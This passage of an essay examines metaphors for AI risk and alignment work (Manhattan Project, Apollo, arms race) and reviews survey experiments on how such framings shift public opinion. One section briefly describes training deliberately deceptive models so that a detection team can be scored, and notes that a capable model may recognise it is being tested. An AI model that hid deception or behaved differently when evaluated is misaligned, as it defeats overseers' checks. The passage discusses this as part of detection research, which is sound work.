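The fourth assumption might be false because nobody can align a system far more capable than people, or nobody can do it in time. Unlike the bomb's designers, alignment researchers have no theory that implies they can succeed.

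A crash programme could work without the first assumption, because engineers can aim for a certain level of reliability instead of a yes-or-no result. It could even work with an arbitrary definition if its funders agreed on one. But it can hardly work without the fifth, because a manager who can't measure progress can't tell whether a persuasive team is also promising.

Friederich and Dung also warn that this framing may lead society to develop and deploy AI faster than is responsible. If alignment is a technical problem that a well-funded team is about to solve, companies have little reason to slow down in the meantime, and none once the team announces success. Hammond's proposal fits this pattern, since his project would train dangerous models sooner than the market would. He chose the Manhattan Project analogy partly to set himself apart from people who want to pause AI research, because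 that project "didn't seek to decelerate the construction of atomic weaponry, but to master it". But he wants the training to happen in sealed buildings, and he accepts that the results might justify shutting everything down. Dickens, however, uses Apollo to accuse AI companies of recklessness, so comparing alignment to a great engineering project doesn't always make people favour speed.

### Parts of the problem as engineering goals

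Supporters of a crash programme can reply that researchers can work on parts of alignment without defining the whole. *Bringing more expertise to bear on alignment*, based on a talk Irving gave in October 2025, moves from the broad definition to more detailed problems so that experts from other fields can help. Two parts that look suitable for engineering goals are interpretability, which means reading a model's internal workings, and testing a model for deception.

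Hammond's essay describes an early attempt to measure interpretability. OpenAI used GPT-4 to write an explanation of every neuron, or basic computing unit, in the much smaller GPT-2. Of the 307,200 neurons, about 1,000, or 0.3 per cent, received explanations that accounted for at least 80 per cent of what they did. A government could fund a project to raise that share to 50 per cent by a certain year.

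But OpenAI's researchers also found that most of the neurons they could explain well were not very interesting. The interesting ones tend to respond to several unrelated things at once. A team aiming for 50 per cent could explain many dull neurons and still not know whether the model was dangerous. A better test would be whether the explanations let people predict what a model will do in untested situations.

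For deception, Hammond endorses Paul Christiano's idea of deliberately training AI systems to be bad. Suppose that one team trains 200 models, half of them to deceive their users in some hidden circumstance, and a second team has to identify the deceptive half. Managers can track the second team's score from year to year. If the team found all 100 deceptive models, statisticians could be 95 per cent confident that its method misses no more than about 3 per cent of similar deceptive models. But deception that develops on its own during training may be quite different from deception that a researcher planted, and a capable model may recognise that it is being tested.

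Diamandis lists several existing measures, including a benchmark for honesty and a tool that audits models automatically, but no agreed, independent benchmark for alignment. Engineering goals therefore make sense for a crash programme on interpretability or on detecting deception. Even if such a programme met every target, someone would still have to judge whether the results were good enough to release a particular system, and for what use.

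### Apollo as a model for a national AGI programme

In *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, Chessen and Martell (2025) recommend Apollo for a wider purpose. They want the United States to lead in AGI, but think a secret, military and highly centralised project would be a strategic mistake. Matt Chessen works on the geopolitics of AGI at the RAND Corporation, and Craig Martell was the Pentagon's first chief digital and AI officer.

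Their first reason is public trust. By their count, nuclear power has killed only 11 people in the United States in 70 years, yet its adoption slowed sharply because people associated it with nuclear weapons and feared radiation. Their second is that a race to build data centres and power stations would suit China, which plans 150 new reactors between 2020 and 2035. They also expect AGI to be a general-purpose technology that will most benefit the country that applies it best, rather than a "wonder weapon" whose mere existence would bring decisive advantage. They see Apollo as a public, civilian effort that drew in the whole of society. Martell's mother earned a mathematics degree in 1962 on a scholarship connected with it.

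An Apollo-style programme would have seven aims: to spread AI through society, build useful civilian applications, fund neglected approaches to AGI, research safety and security, assemble national data, expand the energy supply, and conduct diplomacy with China. Safety research is one part of a plan to build and spread AGI, included partly because accidents would discourage people from using the technology. Chessen and Martell say each historical project consumed 0.4 per cent of GDP a year, or $100 billion today, but Stine's figure is for peak spending.

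Apollo's history supports their argument only in part. On 25 May 1961, President Kennedy asked Congress to commit the country to landing a man on the Moon and returning him safely by the end of the decade. Anyone with a television could tell whether NASA had succeeded. Success would be harder to judge for any of Chessen and Martell's seven aims. Live Science's *Can Energy Innovation Learn From the Manhattan and Apollo Projects?* quotes researchers who made a related objection to an Apollo programme for energy. Apollo and the Manhattan Project each served one customer, the government, and could succeed without wide adoption by people and firms, which Chessen and Martell's programme would need.

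The landing determined what NASA built and when, although NASA's *The Apollo Program* (2023) says the project's goals went beyond it, and the scholarships were real. Chessen and Martell mention in passing a better, if less stirring, precedent for spreading AI, the agricultural extension offices, which had no deadline and helped American farmers adopt new methods.

Chessen and Martell hope that presenting AGI as peaceful science will reduce the danger of conflict with China. But Apollo was itself a race. Kennedy made his request six weeks after the Soviet cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin became the first person in space. *A rocket interpretability analogy* adds that NASA's work on rockets and satellites probably helped the American armed forces, so the programme was less purely civilian than it looked. The race was still fairly safe, because the Soviet Union lost prestige rather than security by coming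 second. The same would be true of coming second in AGI if Chessen and Martell are right that AGI is no wonder weapon. If they are wrong, China would have as much to fear from an AGI that Americans built in public as from a secret one.

They also say that the choice between the Manhattan Project and Apollo models is more than branding, but the Trump administration's use of both for one programme suggests otherwise. Its order for the Genesis Mission compares it to the Manhattan Project, and the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, called it the largest marshalling of federal scientific resources since Apollo, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump's moonshot*. The AI Futures Project's *Early US policy priorities for AGI* calls such comparisons "fairly lossy abstractions". A government that wants an open programme has to specify who may see the research and who can stop it,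 whichever name it uses.

Apollo is most useful to AI developers as an example of how to respond to an accident. In January 1967 a fire during a ground test killed three astronauts. NASA flew no crews for 21 months while engineers redesigned the spacecraft, and it still met Kennedy's deadline. This shows that a project under great pressure can stop and fix a fault, provided the accident leaves people able to do so.

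Apollo is a poor model for sustaining an institution. NASA's budget peaked in 1966, three years before the first landing. The agency later cancelled three planned missions, and the last crew left the Moon in December 1972. The Manhattan Project's facilities also declined after the war, and the Federation of American Scientists records that the American nuclear programme languished until the late 1940s. A Moon programme can end once its crews have returned, but AI developers will need safety research for as long as they keep building new systems.

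### Which work gets done

People who picture a crash programme will favour work that large teams can do against measurable milestones. Much of this work is worth doing, and some of it doesn't require a national project. The think tank IFP collected 16 concrete proposals, some of them for risks that companies have little incentive to address. One has since won grants to explore a nonprofit that would remove a common class of security flaws from software. Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* (2026) invites people to start ambitious AI safety initiatives, each tackling a problem that "no one owns".

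The idea of a crash programme suits conceptual research less well, because having ten times as many researchers doesn't produce a difficult idea ten times as fast. According to *A genealogy of AI safety*, work on foundations and strategy fell from 67 per cent of notable events in the field between 2005 and 2013 to 6 per cent between 2024 and 2026, while technical safety rose to about 60 per cent. The field grew a great deal in that time, so the amount of conceptual work may not have fallen. But if Friederich and Dung are right that people don't yet know what they mean by alignment, it would be a mistake to neglect this work.

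Institutions are also easy to overlook, because inspectors, courts and safety agencies have no launch date and succeed mostly by preventing harm. *A genealogy of AI safety* found that one category of governance funding rose from $0.4 million in 2018 to $18.4 million in 2023, still a small sum despite the rapid growth. AlgorithmWatch, a group that studies the social effects of automated systems, contrasts this sort of neglect with the $336 million that Open Philanthropy directed to alignment research, and objects to a framing in which superintelligence is humanity's destiny.

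A crash programme for alignment also assumes that somebody will build the system. Herd and cousin_it (2026), in *How should we split focus between aligning AI vs. slowing it down?*, debate whether people who worry about AI should fund alignment or efforts to slow AI down, and say the choice is not obvious. Alexander (2026), in *Against SURA*, describes how the two might fit together. He would prefer a worldwide pause, ideally lasting decades, in which researchers could work on alignment without hurry. If that proves impossible, the leading companies that take alignment seriously would pause together for as long as their joint lead lasted, perhaps two months or six, and use very advanced AI to help with alignment research during that time.

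That fallback would be a crash programme in the full sense. Alexander calls it dangerous but finds it hard to think of a better option if the race goes on. Apollo 11 could have flown in 1970 if it had not been ready by the end of 1969, but the deadline for this programme would depend on how quickly the next company caught up. When time ran out, the companies would release a system they hoped was aligned, whatever state the research had reached.

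## What experiments show about urgent metaphors

A metaphor can mislead people only if they draw the conclusions it suggests, and psychologists can test whether they do. They randomly assign volunteers to read versions of an article that differ only in the metaphor used, then compare their answers to a set of questions. Most of the relevant experiments are about climate change, which, like AI risk, is a large, abstract danger that people are creating.

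### War, race or issue

For *Metaphors for the War (or Race) Against Climate Change*, Flusberg, Matlock and Thibodeau (2017) gave about 3,000 Americans a short article on US efforts to cut carbon emissions. The article described a war against climate change, a race against it, or simply the issue of climate change. Readers of the war version saw more urgency and risk than readers of the race version, and were more willing to change their habits. Readers of the plain version tended to fall in between. This result was the same whether the target date was near or distant.

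If anything, calling the effort a race made climate change seem slightly less urgent than using no metaphor. But an arms race involves weapons and a human opponent, which a race against climate change does not. The phrase "AI arms race" borrows from both war and racing, and we can't tell from this experiment which one readers respond to.

Hinić (2023), a master's student at the University of Zagreb, tested the war metaphor in *Utjecaj metafore rata i vremenskog roka na percepciju klimatskih promjena*. She recruited 310 Croatians through Facebook groups and by asking acquaintances to pass on the questionnaire. They read an article about climate change that called on citizens either to join a battle or to deal with a problem, and that gave the government either 10 or 100 years to cut emissions. Neither the metaphor nor the deadline significantly affected any of her measures, which covered urgency,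 worry, willingness to change habits, confidence that Croatia would meet its target, and how upset readers felt. The average urgency rating was about 4.2 out of 5 both with and without the war metaphor.

Ratings that high leave little room for a metaphor to raise them. Hinić's volunteers were mostly educated women, their average belief in climate change was 4.78 out of 5, and only 21 of them placed themselves on the political right. Her sample of 310 people was also small, giving her a good chance of detecting a difference only if it was at least about a third of a standard deviation, a measure of how much people's answers vary. Hinić describes the American effect as small, and she had no race version, so she could only test the smaller difference between war and plain wording. Her result therefore doesn't refute the American one, but it suggests that talk of war adds little for people who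 are already worried.

Gaele, Okonski and Martinez-Cruz (2025), in *The climate battle in America*, tested the war metaphor on 63 liberals and 63 conservatives in the United States. It frightened both groups, especially Republicans, but changed attitudes mainly among Democrats. The small sample makes the comparison between the parties tentative, but the result suggests that advocates can frighten readers without persuading them.

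### A danger that approaches and a danger that people approach

Tegmark used both an asteroid, which comes towards people who are standing still, and a cliff, which people walk towards, in one article. The same three American researchers, Flusberg, Matlock and Thibodeau, tested this difference in a second experiment, reported in *Thinking about the future* (2017). They gave 2,362 Americans an article about climate change headed either "Disaster quickly coming our way" or "We're moving quickly towards disaster". In half the articles the movement was slow instead. The researchers expected the approaching disaster to seem more serious, because people who are fixed in place can't control when it arrives.

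People who had read about an approaching disaster took climate change slightly more seriously than the other group. Their combined score for urgency, perceived risk and willingness to change habits was about 0.07 standard deviations higher. If one picked a reader at random from each group, the one from the disaster group would take climate change more seriously about 52 times in 100. The effect was strongest among people who doubted that burning fossil fuels warms the planet. Readers' existing beliefs about this predicted their answers far better than the wording did.

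When the disaster was coming quickly, readers who saw it as approaching were also slightly more hopeful that people could solve the problem. Flusberg and colleagues suggest that people who feel they can't stop an event may reassure themselves that they can deal with it. The evidence that speed made a difference is weak, because the test for it did not reach the usual threshold for statistical significance. The main result on seriousness only just reached that threshold, and Hinić reports that a Croatian team found no effect from the same pair of metaphors in 2023.

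An advocate therefore adds almost no urgency by comparing AI to an asteroid rather than a cliff. The experiment is also some evidence against the fear that the asteroid metaphor hides the option of stopping. Its questions were partly about cutting energy use, a cause of the danger, and readers who saw the disaster as approaching were, if anything, slightly keener to cut it. But the article they read named emissions cuts as the remedy, whereas someone who compares AI to an asteroid may not mention that companies could stop building it.

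### How much a metaphor usually changes

These small effects are typical. Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues (2024), in *The Psychology of Framing*, review three meta-analyses, which pool the results of many experiments. Two compared metaphors with literal language and found correlations of 0.07 and 0.09 between metaphor and persuasion, so metaphor accounted for less than 1 per cent of the variation in people's answers. The third covered political language and found an average effect of 0.11 standard deviations, with a larger effect on beliefs (0.29) than on attitudes (0.10).

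The correlation rose to 0.42 when a message on a familiar subject used a single, fresh metaphor near the beginning. Metaphors also work best when people know the source well and can see how its parts correspond to the target. An asteroid should therefore persuade more people than a hinge, because people can easily picture an impact, while a hinge has few parts that could correspond to anything in AI risk. "Arms race" is easy to understand but no longer fresh. These predictions come from the general pattern, and nobody has confirmed them for AI.

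Metaphors can also affect which remedy people prefer, which matters more for policy than how worried they are. In an experiment that Hinić describes, Paul Thibodeau and Lera Boroditsky told some readers that crime was a beast threatening a city and others that it was a virus infecting it. Readers of the beast version more often proposed tougher laws and punishment, while readers of the virus version more often proposed prevention and social reform. Critics of AI metaphors fear that the words used to describe AI can change which policies people choose in the same way.

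Part of such an effect may come from answer options that repeat the metaphor's wording. In an experiment that Flusberg and colleagues describe, participants read several short problems, including one that presented deadlock in Congress as either a battle or a piece of political theatre. They then chose between two remedies. The remedy that fitted the metaphor had an advantage of 13.4 per cent when the options repeated the image, for example by offering to "bring a truce to the war". The advantage fell to 7.8 per cent when the options were in plain words. A pollster who mentions an AI arms race should therefore expect more support for racing when the question is about "falling behind" than when it is about spending.

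Violent images can also backfire. The same review mentions a far-right message that called immigrants a plague and left its readers more favourable to immigration.

### Warnings about an AI arms race

The most relevant experiment on AI comes from a survey of 2,000 Americans by Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe, published by the Center for the Governance of AI (2019). Everyone first read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. A control group of about 500 read nothing more. Three other groups of about the same size each read a short news article:

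- a nationalist one, in which a security official urged heavy investment to stay ahead of China;
- one warning that the race could lead to a catastrophic war, with a quotation from Elon Musk;
- one giving a similar warning, with a quotation from Stephen Hawking about using AI for the good of the world.

Participants then gave their views on two statements. One was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this made the arms race worse. The other was that it should work hard to cooperate with China, even if this meant giving up some American advantages.

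| Article | Agree with more military AI | Disagree with more military AI | Agree with cooperation | Disagree with cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 14% | 49% | 16% |
| Nationalist | 48% | 17% | 46% | 19% |
| Risk of war (Musk) | 46% | 20% | 50% | 16% |
| Common humanity (Hawking) | 50% | 13% | 51% | 15% |

Only the article with Musk's warning had a significant effect, and only on military investment. The share who agreed with such investment fell by three percentage points, and the share who disagreed rose by six. In the Center for the Governance of AI's chapter *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, Zhang and Dafoe write that the article lowered agreement by 27 per cent, which could be misread to mean that more than a quarter of supporters changed their minds.

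The 27 per cent appears to be the fall in an average score. Zhang and Dafoe scored answers from −2 for strong disagreement to +2 for strong agreement. If everyone who answered "don't know" is given the average score, the mean is about 0.61 in the control group and 0.45 among those who read the warning, which is 27 per cent lower. The percentage is large because the average was close to zero on this scale. If the same answers were scored from 1 to 5, the mean would fall from 3.61 to 3.45, or by less than 5 per cent. The effect is about 0.15 standard deviations, which is ordinary for a short persuasive message.

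Why this article worked is also uncertain. The Hawking article warned of disaster too, yet it left opinions on military spending almost unchanged. The hopeful end of Hawking's quotation may have softened the warning, or readers may have responded differently to the two men. Three articles and two statements gave six chances to find an effect, so someone should repeat the experiment before advocates rely on it.

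The nationalist article did not increase support for military AI, which is surprising if race language is as powerful as its critics fear. But everyone in the experiment, including the control group, had already read that an arms race was beginning, so the experiment compares different reactions to that race and can't show the effect of the phrase itself.

A Gallup poll suggests that news of a rival's programme may matter much more than the language around it. According to Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025), 39 per cent of 3,128 Americans supported developing AI-enabled weapons and 48 per cent opposed it. Support rose to 53 per cent when the question included the premise that another country was building them. Someone who wants to restrain an arms race may therefore do more good by establishing what China is doing than by finding a gentler metaphor. Similarly,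 a false report that China is ahead could do more harm than any slogan.

In Zhang and Dafoe's survey, support for more military investment was almost unrelated to support for cooperation, with a correlation of −0.05, and 29 per cent of those who favoured cooperation also wanted more military investment. Among readers of the Musk article, the correlation was −0.12, according to the Center for the Governance of AI, so they were slightly more likely to see a conflict between the two.

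In a January 2026 survey of 9,000 people in nine countries, those who saw more risk in AI were more supportive of military AI (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026, *Beyond Killer Robots*). The researchers had expected the opposite, and suggest that some people may regard military AI as a strategic necessity in a dangerous world. Belief in AI's benefits was a stronger predictor of support, and in every country people were least willing to accept weapons that kill without human control. Because the survey shows only that these opinions go together, it can't show that a warning about AI would make anyone favour arming with it. In Zhang and Dafoe's experiment, a warning made people less likely to favour it.

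A much smaller pilot, reported in *conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates*, a post on the forum LessWrong, tested whether picturing a war makes cooperation seem more likely. A scenario of national conflict driven by AI raised the estimated chance of a mutual US-Chinese pause from 13 to 19 per cent. With 42 participants, the difference may well be due to chance.

### Fear, hope and jobs

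Other researchers have tested the tone and subject of warnings about AI instead of their metaphors. For an Oxford master's dissertation, a student named Johanna divided 1,200 Americans into four groups. Three groups each read a different article explaining how advanced AI might cause a catastrophe through misuse or loss of control, and the fourth was a control group. One article focused on the dangers, one focused on promising efforts to reduce them, and one moved from fear to hope.

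The frightening article raised people's estimates of the risk most. Nine per cent of its readers called the existential risk "extremely high", compared with 2 per cent of the control group. It also increased support for a six-month pause in some AI development more than the other articles did. All three articles increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI. Average support was highest among readers of the hopeful article, but the differences between the three were not significant. Readers found the frightening article less credible. Support for regulation depended partly on whether people thought it would work.

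An advocate who wants a pause may therefore have a reason to frighten people, while one who wants a regulator should also explain how it would reduce the danger. Johanna asks readers to interpret the results with caution because the study tested too many things without firm hypotheses. A commenter also pointed out that the study used only one article for each tone, so some other difference between the articles could explain the results.

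In *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues argue that campaigners should talk less about extinction. They showed 1,063 Americans 18 messages, three on each of six themes, and asked which would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition. In each of 15 questions, participants chose the most and least compelling of four messages. Messages about jobs ranked first overall, those about children second and those about existential risk last. Existential risk ranked last or second-last in most groups, but fourth among 18- to 24-year-olds.

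The method ranks messages against one another, so a message that came last could still persuade many people, and the top message might not lead anyone to sign a petition. With only three messages per theme, one bad sentence can also greatly lower a theme's result, as happened to the mental-health theme with a line about an AI therapist that made someone doubt reality. In focus groups, people cared a great deal about jobs but rarely saw the risk to their own employment as a political issue, because they thought it was up to them to retrain.

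Trippenbach and colleagues, who work in advocacy, think existential risk did poorly because people are reluctant to think about death and find it hard to relate to something that has never happened. They hope that concern about jobs and children will create demand for rules that also reduce the larger risks. This is possible, but people worried about jobs might ask for retraining and wage protection, neither of which makes a superintelligence easier to control. They also did their fieldwork in October 2025, nearly a year before the public argument over Hubinger's estimate, so people may rank the messages differently now.

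A longer argument can change people's views more than a slogan, at least among those who choose to hear it. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* describes an evening at Harvard in March 2026 when Nate Soares spoke for 13 minutes and then talked for about 35 minutes with the host, who raised counterarguments, followed by audience questions. Among the 89 people who answered surveys both before and after, the average estimate of the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment rose from about 51 to 57 per cent, although 61 per cent of them did not change their answer. Of the 15 people who knew little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them.

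The newcomers' response fits the idea that warnings work best on people who have not yet made up their minds. But there was no control group, the audience had chosen to attend a talk based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and Soares, the speaker, co-authored the study. Nobody can separate the effect of his images from the effects of his arguments, the discussion or the company of other worried people.

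### Leading China and keeping AI safe

Many Americans already think of AI as a contest. In Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), a June survey of 3,488 adults, 43 per cent said it was extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in AI, 34 per cent said it was somewhat important, and 22 per cent said it mattered little or not at all. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to give one of the top two answers (54 per cent against 34), as were people aged 65 or over than those under 30 (56 per cent against 26). Three times as many Americans thought China was ahead as thought the United States was.

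A year earlier, RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reported much stronger support. Of the 2,000 Americans surveyed, 72 per cent rated the importance of US leadership at 6 or more out of 10, and 37 per cent gave it a 10. RAND concluded that the public sees AI as a contest the country must win. But someone who answers 6 out of 10 hardly thinks leadership is crucial, and Pew's figures look similar if one adds those who called it "somewhat" important. Both polls show that most Americans would like the US to lead, but not that most think leadership is worth any sacrifice.

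Neither Pew nor RAND asked people to choose between leading China and having safety rules, so politicians can't cite these answers as evidence that voters would give up such rules to win. Zhang and Dafoe came closer because both of their statements included a downside. In their control group, about half agreed that the United States should cooperate with China even if that meant losing some American advantages, and about half agreed that it should invest in military AI even if that made the race worse. The survey was done before ChatGPT, so public opinion may have changed.

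### The comparisons still missing

No published experiment appears to compare the precipice, the hinge of history and the asteroid as descriptions of AI. None appears to compare the Manhattan Project with Apollo, or the phrase "arms race" with a plain account of the same competition. Advocates who say that one of these images alerts people to the danger, and critics who say that it misleads them, are relying on experiments about other subjects or on their own impressions. No one has tested Leong's suggestion that pairing an analogy with a plausible rival makes it less misleading.

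Such an experiment would need about 1,600 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations between two images, so comparing four images with a plain version would take about 8,000. Every group should read the same facts about AI, with only the image changed. The questions should cover not just worry but also the conclusions that the images are supposed to suggest, such as when the danger will arrive, whether it will end, whether companies could stop it and who should act.

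Researchers should also ask the follow-up questions weeks later. The experiments with articles asked for people's opinions soon after they had read a single text, and the Harvard survey measured opinions the same evening. In ordinary life, people hear competing metaphors for years. A tiny effect might fade within a day, or it might build up as many speeches repeat the same phrase.

None of these studies tested whether a metaphor changes what AI researchers work on, what companies release or what officials fund. This is the largest gap in the evidence, because those choices matter most. A metaphor might affect officials less than the public, since they have advisers, more time and interests of their own, or it might affect them more, if a phrase such as "Manhattan Project" determines which options their staff prepare. Researchers would be fairly easy to test. AI Impacts already gives random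 groups of them differently worded questions about risk. It could vary the metaphor in the same way, then ask each group how it would divide a research budget.
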